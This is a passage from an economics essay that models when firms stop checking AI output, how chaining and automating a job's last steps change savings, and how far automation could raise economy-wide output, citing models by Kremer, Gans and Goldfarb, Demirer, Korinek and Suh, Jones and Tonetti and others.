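If a reviewer catches only a share d of the errors, checked work costs R + (1 − p)[dF + (1 − d)L], and the second threshold becomes

1 − p = R/[d(L − F)]

A worse checker is worth less, so the firm stops checking at a lower AI accuracy. With d at 80%, checking pays only between 81% and 96.8% accuracy, rather than between 33% and 97.4%. Each percentage point of accuracy in that range is worth $644 instead of $180, because a more accurate AI now also reduces printed errors. This makes the first kink sharper and the second gentler.

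If reviewers catch too few errors, the middle stage, in which people check the AI's work, disappears. For the translation firm, the threshold is 36% of errors. Below that, the firm keeps its translators until the AI's accuracy reaches 92.8%, then switches directly to unchecked AI, cutting human work from 300 hours to zero at once. Reviewers can be that bad in practice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

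Checking may also get worse as AI gets better. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points to evidence that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so verifying output can cost more when it is very accurate. A reviewer whose pay depends on final accuracy also gains little by looking hard for rare errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as one over the AI's error rate. Reducing errors from 5% to 1% raises this minimum pay fivefold. More sophisticated accuracy-based schemes slow this growth but can't stop it. In the three-method model, R then rises as the AI approaches the threshold, so the saving from checked work levels off or falls, and the turn at the threshold is sharper.

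Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one found. The reward for staying attentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes, so R can stay roughly constant.

### When better AI makes things worse

The proof that value can't jump assumes that whoever decides to stop checking knows the error rate and bears the whole loss, but neither is guaranteed. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when 30% were, it mostly stopped checking, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. No briefs did when the reviewer was told the true rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that people who overrate an AI system can reduce their own effort faster than the system improves, so that over some range a better system produces worse joint results.

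Errors may also cost people outside the firm. Suppose each printed error costs readers $50 on top of the firm's $50. The firm ignores the readers' loss and stops checking at 97.4% accuracy, as before. Its own saving doesn't jump at that point, but the combined saving to the firm and its readers drops from $11,534 to $5,069 per book, and recovers only at about 98.7% accuracy. Huang and colleagues find the same kind of drop inside organisations, where a worker chooses how carefully to check and the employer bears most of the damage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the pressure towards unchecked use will grow, because the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it.

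### More customers

The calculations so far hold the number of books fixed, but cheaper translation attracts people who couldn't afford it before. As in the earlier example of monthly accounts, suppose the price equals the cost (here including the loss from errors) and customers spend $180,000 a year in total, whatever the price. They then buy ten translations a year at $18,000 each, or about 28 at $6,466.

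The benefit to buyers grows by about $5,000 a year per point of accuracy just before the second threshold, about $70,000 just after it, and $180,000 at 99% accuracy. Without the extra customers, the benefit would grow at a constant rate beyond the threshold. The firm may keep little of this gain. One reader of Infante's essay expected the firm to go out of business soon after the threshold, because customers could use the machine directly.

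Extra demand also hides the approaching threshold from anyone watching employment. Before the firm had AI, ten books a year at 300 hours each took 3,000 hours of human work. With AI, 28 books at 108 hours each also take about 3,000, and the firm employs as many people throughout the checked stage as it did before. If customers are more sensitive to price than this, it hires more. Infante says this happened with programmers after the invention of the compiler, which translates human-readable code into code that machines can run. At the second threshold, human work falls to zero however many books there are. That removes all 3,000 hours, compared with about 1,080 if the firm had stayed at ten books a year.

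## Is automating the last step of a job worth more than the first?

Closing a company's books takes several steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. Suppose the bookkeeper spends a day on each of five steps: gathering documents, posting bills, reconciling the bank account, working out accruals and writing the report. If software takes over one step completely and nothing else changes, the firm saves a day's pay, $400, whether that step is the first to be automated or the last.

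Even in the simplest case, where each automated step saves the same amount of money, each one increases output per worker by more than the last. A bookkeeper who works 20 days a month and does all five one-day steps herself closes four sets of accounts. With one step automated she closes five, and with two, three and four automated she closes 6.7, 10 and 20. The first automated step adds one set a month, while the fourth adds ten. Once all five are automated, her time no longer limits the number of sets. The increase in output is worth money only if customers want the extra accounts.

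The straight line assumes that automating one of a bookkeeper's five steps saves a firm a fifth of the bookkeeper's wage. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas argues that a firm has much more reason to spend $10 million on automating a job's only remaining task than on one task among twenty, because only the former eliminates the worker's wage. Long-haul truck driving, where one task dominates the job, is therefore more at risk than consulting, which combines seven or eight. But a firm with 100 bookkeepers can share the remaining work among 80 once the first step is automated, and among 60 after the second. It need not wait until a single task is left and then replace its workers overnight, as one reader of the essay concluded firms would. The essay's argument is strongest for small offices and for jobs whose work is hard to divide among fewer people.

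### Steps that multiply

Some jobs are worth little unless every step goes right. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In O-ring production, the qualities of the steps multiply. With five steps,

output = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

where each q can be read as the chance that a step succeeds. If an AI system does all five unaided and gets each right half the time, it closes the books correctly 3% of the time. Perfecting one step raises this to 6%, and perfecting the others in turn raises it to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%. The last repair adds 50 percentage points and the first only three, although the two repairs are identical.

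Multiplication also affects who works with whom. A careful worker adds more beside other careful workers, so firms make the most of their staff by grouping workers of similar skill. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), which extends Kremer's model to workers with two tasks each, relies on both multiplication and perfect matching. Matching matters for interpreting trials of AI because the mix of skills inside one firm can differ a lot from the mix across a whole trade.

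The doubling depends on nobody correcting the work between steps. If a bookkeeper corrects each step before the next one begins, only the original error has to be fixed, and the effects of errors add instead of multiplying.

### What the worker does with the freed time

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's multiplication to a job that people and machines share. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among her steps, and the quality of each step is proportional to the time she gives it. When a machine takes over one step, she spends longer on the others. With k of n steps automated, output is

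θᵏ × [ah/(n − k)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where θ is the machine's quality, h the worker's total time and a her productivity. In the table, the bookkeeper has five days, and a step she spends one day on has a quality of 1.

| Steps automated | Days per remaining step | Output if θ = 1 | Output if θ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
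| 4 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | none | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Even a machine that does a step worse than the worker can raise output, because she takes more care over the other steps. For the first step, any θ above 0.41 raises output. Her pay can rise too, since the quality of her remaining work multiplies everything the machines do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's steps depend on one another, indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the job's automatable tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

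Automating the last step has the opposite effect. At θ = 1 it cuts output per job from 5 to 1, because the machine replaces a person who was spending five days on a single step. But the firm then pays no wage and can run as many copies of the job as it can rent machines for. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, describes the same reversal in the demand for labour: automating some steps of a task raises demand for human work on the rest, but automating all of them lowers demand for labour.

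Now suppose renting the machine for each step costs as much as the whole job originally produced. Below a machine quality of about 0.805, the firm automates nothing. Just above it, the firm automates two steps at once, even though automating only one would still lose money. At that point output jumps from 1 to 3, but renting the two machines costs the extra 2, so the firm gains nothing and its profit has a kink rather than a jump. This is what Gans and Goldfarb mean by adoption in bundles, where the firm reorganises abruptly although machine quality improves smoothly.

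The numbers in the table are so large because they are calculated as if quality rises in proportion to time spent, without limit. That may be roughly right for designing a product or preparing a legal argument. But a bank reconciliation that is correct after one day doesn't improve with four more, so the bookkeeper would do better to spend those days on other clients.

### Checking only the end

In practice a person usually has to check what the AI did. Demirer, Horton and colleagues point out in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) that the person can let the AI do several steps in a row, called a chain, and check only the final result. If that result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain until the result passes.

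Let v be the cost of instructing the AI and checking one attempt, and p its success rate on each step. A step takes 1/p attempts on average, so checking each of n steps separately costs nv/p. A chain of n steps succeeds only if every step does, so checking only at the end costs v/pⁿ. Here are the costs for ten steps, in multiples of v. In the last column, checks can come after any step.

| Success rate per step | Check every step | Check only the end | Cheapest placing of checks |
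| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 14.3 | 35.4 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the firm must choose between the first two methods, it switches to a single check at a success rate of 77.4%. Both methods cost the same at that rate, but each further percentage point of accuracy saves ten times as much just above that rate as just below it. This factor always equals the number of steps, so the change is sharper for longer jobs. Raising the success rate from 70% to 77.4% saves 1.4 checks, raising it from there to 90% saves ten, and raising it from 90% to 99% saves fewer than two. Improvements therefore save the most well before the AI is perfect, and returns diminish again near the top.

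Checking the work partway through makes the rise in savings more gradual. The cheapest plan drops from ten checks to five at 50%, then to four, three and two, and finally to one at 87%. At each switch, the rate at which savings grow at most doubles.

This argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that checking the result of ten steps takes no longer than checking one. Demirer and colleagues note that their mechanism still works with some extra checking time per step, as long as it is less than the step would take by itself. But if checking the final result took as long as checking all ten steps, chaining would never save time. Bookkeeping may be close to that case, because a wrong accrual can leave a plausible profit figure. The second assumption is that each retry is independent of earlier attempts, but an AI system that has misunderstood a lease will probably misunderstand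 it again.

### Which step is the last one?

Chaining makes the value of automating a step depend on the steps next to it. In the earlier example of the five-step accounts, each step costs $400 by hand. In this version of the example, a check costs $100, the AI succeeds 95% of the time on each step it can do, and the last step it learns is the reconciliation, which comes in the middle of the job.

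| Step the AI learns | Cost of a set afterwards | Saving from this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering documents | $1,705 | $295 |
| Posting bills | $1,311 | $394 |
| Working out accruals | $1,016 | $295 |
| Writing the report | $622 | $394 |
| Reconciling the bank | $129 | $492 |

Automating the first step saves a day's pay minus the cost of a check. Automating the last step saves a day's pay and also removes a check, because it joins two chains of automated steps into one. So the last step is worth about two-thirds more than the first, a difference of roughly the cost of two checks. If checks cost only $10, the first and last steps would be worth nearly the same. The savings also depend on the order in which the AI learns the steps. If it learned them from beginning to end, it would save $295 on the first and about $394 on each of the others, including the last.

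Demirer and colleagues give a case where chaining means the AI does a step that a person does better. Of three steps, the AI succeeds on the middle one only 30% of the time, and a person would do that step and the one before it in less time. Assigning each step to whoever does it fastest takes 35.4 units of time, but letting the AI do all three and checking once takes 15.6. In another example, a job has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. It takes 28 units, with no AI used, when the two kinds of step alternate, and about 24 when the two suitable steps are next to each other. We therefore can't work out how much time AI will save just by counting the steps it can do.

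They also trace how the time needed for a two-step job changes as AI improves. A person takes 14 units of time to do the job alone. Quality is measured by the AI's success rate on the easier step, and below 0.5, using the AI saves no time. From 0.5 to about 0.92, the AI does only the easier step, and the time falls to 10.3. Above 0.92, it does both steps with one check, and the time falls to 4 at a quality of 1. More than 60% of the total saving comes as quality rises from about 0.92 to 1. The time saved by each small gain in quality jumps nearly thirtyfold at about 0.92, then falls by about two-thirds by the time quality reaches 1. In this example, the saving is concentrated near the top mainly because one step is much harder than the other. At a quality of 0.9, the AI still fails at the harder step about 70% of the time.

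### Do firms use AI in runs?

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions. Their main data are the task lists for 872 occupations in O*NET, the standard US catalogue of what jobs involve. They used conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify which tasks people already use AI for. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put them in order. A second dataset has 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners listed in sequence.

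The first prediction is that tasks done with AI come in consecutive runs. They do, but the runs are short, averaging 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes. Both averages are higher than in 1,000 random reshufflings of the same data.

The second is that AI use spreads to neighbouring tasks. In a comparison of similar tasks in different occupations, people were four to six percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the one just before or just after. That is a sizeable difference, given that people use AI for only 13% of tasks. Using AI for a task two steps away made no clear difference.

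The third prediction is that AI-suited steps lead to less AI use when they are scattered than when the same number are clustered. The business processes fit this prediction, with one standard deviation more scatter associated with about a third of a standard deviation less AI use. In the occupations, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the order of the occupations' tasks was guessed. That is plausible, but the business data also have a weakness, because each step is given the AI label of the most similar O*NET task.

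These results fit the theory but don't test its most important part. The data don't separate AI work that people check from work they don't, so a person may still be checking every task in a run of AI tasks. People might also use AI for neighbouring tasks simply because they already have the right files open. And since the data are a snapshot, they can't show whether savings accelerate when a firm moves to longer runs.

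### What a machine earns by itself

A machine that can finish a job alone also doesn't need a person to be available. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, work out what that is worth. In their model, people and machines each take on problems of varying difficulty, and those who get stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person or machine for help, which takes up the helper's time. There are more machines than people can work with, so some machines must work alone. Competition makes every machine rent for what those machines earn, which is proportional to the share of problems they solve. If a solved problem is worth $100 and the AI solves 40% of problems alone, a machine rents for $40 per problem.

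If an AI system with the same knowledge can only give advice, any machine without a person to advise stands idle. Idle machines are plentiful, so owners earn no rent on any machine, however good the advice. Total output is lower than with machines that can work alone. The people who use the advice still benefit, the least knowledgeable most of all.

In practice, the price of advice wouldn't fall to zero, because computing power costs money and AI companies don't compete prices all the way down. But the same reasoning explains how an assistant can be very useful to buyers and earn its maker little, and why the ability to work alone matters so much for revenue. In the example, an AI with an 85% success rate can charge $85 for doing the work itself but nothing for giving advice.

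That jump comes from the permission or ability to work alone, not from human-level knowledge in particular. If machines can work alone from the start, their rent rises by a dollar for every percentage point from 1% to 99%. This straight line assumes that a failed attempt costs nothing beyond the machine's time. If every failure also did $900 of damage, a lone machine would lose money until it succeeded 90% of the time, and each point after that would add $10. The loss from unchecked errors, which set the threshold for a single task, would therefore put a kink in the rent as well.

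*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) extends the model to problems that need two kinds of knowledge, with AI ahead of people in one and behind in the other. The rent is again the share of problems machines solve alone, however they communicate with people. If difficulty is spread evenly over both dimensions, this share is the product of the two knowledge levels, as in Kremer's model. A machine that knows everything of one kind and 20% of the other solves 20% of problems, and can solve more only by learning more of the second kind. That learning raises the rent and may lower wages. Wages fall when people and machines can combine partial solutions, because people were being paid to supply the knowledge machines lacked. When each side can only hand over complete solutions, wages can rise instead.

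### Does anything jump when the last person leaves?

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues against the long-standing idea that full automation brings a sudden leap. He argues that before anyone builds a powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the world. By the same reasoning, he argues that when people finally leave a process, machines will have been able to do the remaining work almost as well for some time, so the people will have been modestly improving the output rather than holding it back.

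In the five-step accounts, the AI's last step, the reconciliation, was worth $492 when the AI went straight from useless to 95% reliable. If the AI improves gradually instead, the firm will hand over the step once the AI succeeds about 20% of the time, because five cheap retries with one check each then cost no more than a day of the bookkeeper's work and a second check. The saving is zero at that point and rises to $212 at a success rate of 30%, $376 at 50% and $492 at 95%. The last step is still worth the most, but its value grows gradually, and most of the gain comes early.

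The reorganisations in Gans and Goldfarb and in Demirer and colleagues work like the translation firm's decision to stop checking: staffing, output and the number of machines can all jump, while the firm's net gain only changes slope. In Kremer's model, multiplication makes value rise steeply but smoothly as steps improve. Of these models, only Ide and Talamàs's has a jump in value, and it occurs only when machines with the same knowledge go from advising to working alone.

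Christiano would presumably reply that independence also comes in degrees, and that machines will work alone on easy problems long before hard ones. This is convincing where a worse version of the work still has some value, but less so where it is worthless or forbidden. A law requiring an accountant to sign every set of accounts would limit machines' value to that of advisers, and repealing it would make their value jump, like the end of compulsory checking at the translation firm.

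## Does output across the economy rise faster as the last tasks are automated?

Suppose everything an economy produces takes many kinds of work in fixed proportions, and machines take over a share f of that work at negligible cost. The people who used to do it move to the rest, so each remaining task has 1/(1 − f) times as many workers as before. The machines can keep up with any pace, so output grows by the same factor:

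output after ÷ output before = 1/(1 − f)

Output is twice the original level when machines do half the work, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. The first ten percentage points of automation add 11% of the original output, while the ten points from 80% to 90% add 500%. The calculation for a whole country is the same as for a bookkeeper who closes more sets of accounts as software takes over her steps.

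The curve is convex throughout, and output doubles each time the work left to people halves. Going from 98% to 99% automation therefore raises output by the same proportion as going from zero to 50%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back the rest weak links, and concludes that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them, which delays the large gains.

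### When tasks can replace one another

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Fixed proportions are an extreme case, where σ is zero and no substitution is possible, just as extra flour can't make up for missing eggs. When σ is above 1, substitution is easy enough that whatever gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending. Epoch AI illustrates σ below 1 with farming, which shrank to 1–2% of the US economy as it became more productive, and σ above 1 with textiles, which became a larger part of Britain's economy once power looms made cloth cheap.

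If all tasks are equally important and σ is below 1, giving machines unlimited productivity in a share f of them multiplies output by

[1/(1 − f)]^(1/(1 − σ)) if the freed workers move to other tasks

[1/(1 − f)]^(σ/(1 − σ)) if they don't

| Substitution | Freed workers | 50% automated | 90% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0 | move | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| σ = 0 | don't move | 1 | 1 | 1 |
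| σ = 0.3 | move | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| σ = 0.3 | don't move | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| σ = 0.5 | move | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| σ = 0.5 | don't move | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Whether people can change jobs matters as much as how many tasks machines can do. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and people can't change jobs, automating 99% of tasks adds nothing to output, because the other 1% still gets done at the old rate. The curve is convex in all the other rows, but at σ = 0.3, if people can't change jobs, automating 99% of tasks raises output only sevenfold.

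The second formula, in which f is the automated tasks' share of total costs, comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited productivity in everything software now does would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. Unlimited productivity in cognitive labour worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth at 0.3, raise it by half at 0.5, and more than triple it at 0.75. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links, which is plausible given how widely these figures vary.

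### When the machines run short

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, drop the assumption made so far that machines are free and unlimited. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) They rank tasks by complexity and use an automation index to mark the most complex task that machines can do. The stock of machines, K, measured by how many workers they can replace, and the number of workers, L, are both fixed. The table applies their formula to an economy with ten times as much machine labour as human labour. They study only values of σ below 1, but the formula also works for values above 1.

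| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, σ = 0 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| 80% | 5 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 100% | 11 | 11 | 11 |

All three columns end at eleven times the original output, since full automation adds ten units of machine labour to one of human labour. With fixed proportions, output rises faster and faster until machines can do 91% of tasks, then stops rising. At σ = 0.5, the rise speeds up and then slows down. When tasks replace one another easily, each additional task automated adds less than the one before, and automating the first half of the tasks brings more than three quarters of the gain.

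So in this economy, automating the last tasks adds nothing to output. Once the share of tasks automated passes K/(K + L), which is 10/11 here, the machines are spread too thinly for automating another task to help. With equal amounts of machine and human labour, this threshold is 50%, and full automation only doubles output. With a hundred times as much machine labour as human labour, it is 99%. Automating the last tasks can therefore be very valuable, but only in an economy that already has the machines to do them or can build them quickly.

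Automation raises wages while it is well below the threshold, because plentiful machine output makes the remaining human work more valuable. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten times as much machine labour and σ = 0.2, the wage peaks at nearly seven times its starting level when machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. It then falls by about 85%, and from the threshold onwards a worker earns exactly as much as a machine. Output keeps rising while wages fall. Building more machines raises the threshold again, so over time wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation within five or twenty years makes the economy grow up to ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case, while wages collapse.

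If some input can't grow at all, such as minerals, they find that growth eventually stops and the outlook for wages is even worse. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ = 0.3, if energy accounts for 5% of costs and nobody can produce more of it, unlimited amounts of everything else raise output only 3.6-fold. The limit is the same if the 5% is human work that is never automated.

Growiec studies the step from partial to full automation. As long as people have to do one essential sub-task, adding machines raises output per worker only towards a ceiling, and labour's share of income rises towards 100%. Once machines can do every sub-task, output eventually grows in proportion to the number of machines, and labour's share falls towards zero. Automating the last sub-task therefore means that the return on each added machine levels off instead of shrinking towards zero.

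Whether output jumps when the last task is automated depends on whether machines were idle beforehand. Suppose a product needs equal amounts of two sub-tasks, and a worker or a machine can do one unit of either in a day. With 100 workers and 1,000 machines that can do only the first sub-task, output is 100 a day and 900 machines stand idle. If the machines become able to do the second as well, output jumps to 550. Few firms would buy 900 machines to leave idle, but data centres built for other work could provide the spare capacity. Growiec notes that computing capacity has been doubling every two or three years, while world GDP doubles every twenty or thirty.

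His own example is photography, where Kodak employed 145,300 people at its peak and Instagram started with a team of fifteen. The contrast is striking for jobs but less so for output, because Instagram's users take the pictures on phones that other companies' workers make.

### Work that needs a body

AI will probably reach different kinds of work at different times. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose tasks people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching. They treat the two as complements and take their value of σ from estimates of how factories substitute machines for labour. In their model, each addition of AI raises output by less than the last, because the amount of physical work is fixed. For instance, better teaching materials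 help a school only as far as its teachers and classrooms can use them.

In their baseline, wages rise and then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise the whole time intelligence tasks are being automated and level off some time afterward. Their evidence that returns to intelligence diminish is indirect: people with higher IQs aren't proportionately more successful, and each additional researcher contributes less to science. Their result depends on how well AI can substitute for physical work, which neither fact measures. Even if output does saturate, the ceiling could be several times today's output.

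Epoch AI's estimate for remote work makes the opposite assumption. It classifies 34% of US job tasks as remote, and assumes that AI multiplies the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and that about half the displaced people move to other work. In that estimate, US GDP doubles if σ = 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ = 10. Jones and Tonetti's figure for a similar share of the economy was a gain of less than a fifth. Most of the difference comes from σ, and the rest comes mainly from letting people change jobs.

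The case for a high σ rests largely on the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall was due to people leaving work altogether. But the work that moved online was the easiest to move, and government spending supported output. A comparison between skilled and unskilled labour, which doesn't depend on the pandemic, suggests a σ of about 4, but it also comes from changes far smaller than a thousandfold increase.

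A hypothetical clinic shows why the size of the change matters. An online appointment takes three hours of remote work and one on site, an in-person appointment takes one remote and three on site, and patients like both equally. With 100 hours of each kind of work, the clinic can offer 25 appointments of each type, or 50 in all. If a third of the on-site hours become remote, the clinic can still offer 50 by moving some patients online. But a thousandfold increase in remote hours would raise the total only to 100, because every online appointment still needs an hour on site. Someone who had seen only the smaller change would conclude that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes and expect about 25,000. If the remote workers displaced by this increase all retrained for on-site work, the clinic could offer 200.

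The pandemic is evidence that the economy can adapt to large disruptions without collapsing, but it is little evidence of how far output can rise. The doubling looks like a much safer prediction than the tenfold increase, though even the doubling depends on people moving to other work.

### Does extra intelligence lose its value?

A separate argument, which spread in 2026, is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. The economist Noah Smith collected several versions of it that summer in his newsletter, Noahpinion. The AI researcher François Chollet compares adding intelligence to making a ball rounder, which makes little visible difference once the ball is close to perfect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that chance limits performance in many real tasks, and that trained people are already near the limit in tasks such as forecasting elections. Clifford Sosin argues that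 reasoning can fill the gaps between known facts but can't supply new ones, which have to come from contact with the world.

These arguments are mostly about intelligence beyond the human level, whereas the gain in this section's models comes from reaching that level. An AI system that forecasts elections no better than an expert still frees the expert to do something else, and a thousand copies of it can work on a thousand questions. Smith makes a similar point about copying and adds two possible gains that also don't require a machine much cleverer than a person: AI could gather the small, unwritten tricks that make some factories better than others, or exploit patterns too complex for anyone to understand.

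Sosin's version is stronger if it applies to the tasks that people still do. If those tasks are hard because they depend on slow experiments or on information nobody has collected, a more capable model may not automate many of them. The flattening then happens at an earlier step, between capability and the share of tasks automated.

### From computing power to a share of tasks

Forecasts that start from AI progress have to fill in exactly that part of the chain. The takeoff model that Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy in 2023 asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training, or four OOMs, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. If developers add half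 an OOM a year, crossing the gap takes

4 OOMs ÷ 0.5 OOMs a year = 8 years

The full model shortens this to about five years because AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms as it automates more of that research. The median over a wide range of inputs is about three years.

The distance in this calculation is a judgement, and Davidson describes the evidence behind it, from machine learning and biology, as only weakly informative. At the same speed, a distance of one OOM would take two years and a distance of eight would take sixteen. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he explains that he interpolates the training requirements between 20% and 100%, so the path between them is an assumption too.

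*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, makes the link in a similar way. The compute used in training determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run it determines how many digital workers are available for them. The share of tasks automated rises with the logarithm of effective compute along straight-line segments, and users can set how much compute full automation needs. The model includes several of the brakes described above. Displaced workers can all move to other tasks or all leave the labour force, new capital takes time to build, and users can add an input in fixed supply. Epoch AI acknowledges that the real space of tasks may be far more complicated, and that new tasks may appear.

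The result depends largely on how many tasks each further OOM is assumed to automate, which is the only difference between the rows below. Every row starts from AI that does 20% of all work and calculates output as 1/(1 − f). Each cell gives the share automated, f, then output as a multiple of its level without automation.

| Tasks automated per OOM | Start | +1 OOM | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
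| 20 points each time | 20%: 1.25 | 40%: 1.7 | 60%: 2.5 | 80%: 5 | 100%: no limit |
| Half of what is left | 20%: 1.25 | 60%: 2.5 | 80%: 5 | 90%: 10 | 95%: 20 |
| Slowing | 20%: 1.25 | 60%: 2.5 | 73%: 3.75 | 80%: 5 | 84%: 6.25 |
| Slowing more | 20%: 1.25 | 43%: 1.75 | 54%: 2.2 | 60%: 2.5 | 64%: 2.8 |

In the first row, output explodes. In the second, it doubles with each tenfold increase in compute (OOM), which makes it exponential in the logarithm of compute but concave in compute itself. In the third, it rises linearly with OOMs, and in the fourth, it is concave in OOMs. Output is convex in the share of tasks automated in every row, so that convexity alone doesn't make output convex in capability. That also requires that the last tasks not become much harder to automate than the ones before.

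Past automation looks most like the second row, if we replace OOMs with years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by 1.6% to 1.9% a year in each period. Under the simple formula, a steady decline in that share produces steady growth, which fits the economy's fairly stable growth rate over these years. The estimates are shaky because they come from asking ChatGPT to judge long lists of tasks, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

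They also find that automating a task doesn't raise productivity right away, because firms switch to machines at the point when machines and people cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, as the machines improve by at least three percentage points a year more than people do. This is the same pattern as the kink at the translation firm, but across the whole economy.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), argues that even this is too slow and expects growth of at least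 30% by 2040, because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

In the slower future, Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. Growth explodes if machines eventually learn them all, but ends up at about 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks stay with people permanently. The two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

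## What does it cost to check AI's work, or to make checking unnecessary?

When an AI system makes mistakes, a firm that needs reliable work can either pay people to check the results or pay for a system accurate enough that no one has to. The strongest argument that partial automation will last is that both options are expensive, because each gain in accuracy costs more than the one before and people have limited time for checking.

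### The price of accuracy

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Wensu Li, Neil Thompson and colleagues work through this trade-off for computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. In their model, the AI narrows down the possible answers and a person settles what is left. The share of human time saved is

(U₀ − U_AI)/(U₀ − U_req)

where U₀ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, U_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI has looked, and U_req is the uncertainty left at a typical worker's accuracy. When all answers are equally likely, uncertainty is the logarithm of their number. Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal as one of 500 equally likely species, with no errors allowed. An AI that cuts the list to 50 saves 37% of her time, and one that cuts it to five saves 74%. Once the AI is as accurate as a typical worker, it saves all of it.

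To measure the cost of accuracy, Li and colleagues further trained an existing vision model for specific tasks, in 80 combinations of data, model size and difficulty. In one comparison based on their results, using four times the data and a hundred times the training computation raises the share of time saved from 35% to 75% for a task with 500 categories, but only from 80% to 91% for a task with two. Partial automation is the cheapest choice if further accuracy stops paying for itself before the AI matches a typical worker.

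Li and colleagues then applied the model to 420 vision tasks in the US economy. They surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes at these tasks, and how often someone guessing "while blindfolded" would. They call the respondents domain experts, but recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and averaged about ten answers per task. If each firm builds its own systems, only 10.8% of the pay for vision work is worth automating, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. Because most firms are so small, more than 99.99% would automate nothing.

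### Sharing one system

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises earlier work by some of the same researchers, gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time inspecting ingredients. Automating the inspection would save at most $14,400 a year. If one system cost $100,000 a year and saved 90% of this time, and a better one cost $500,000 and saved all of it, both would cost the bakery more than they saved. The figures would be very different if firms shared a system.

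| Bakeries sharing the system | Yearly net saving, 90% system | Yearly net saving, 100% system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −$87,040 | −$485,600 |
| 10 | $29,600 | −$356,000 |
| 100 | $1,196,000 | $940,000 |
| 1,000 | $12,860,000 | $13,900,000 |

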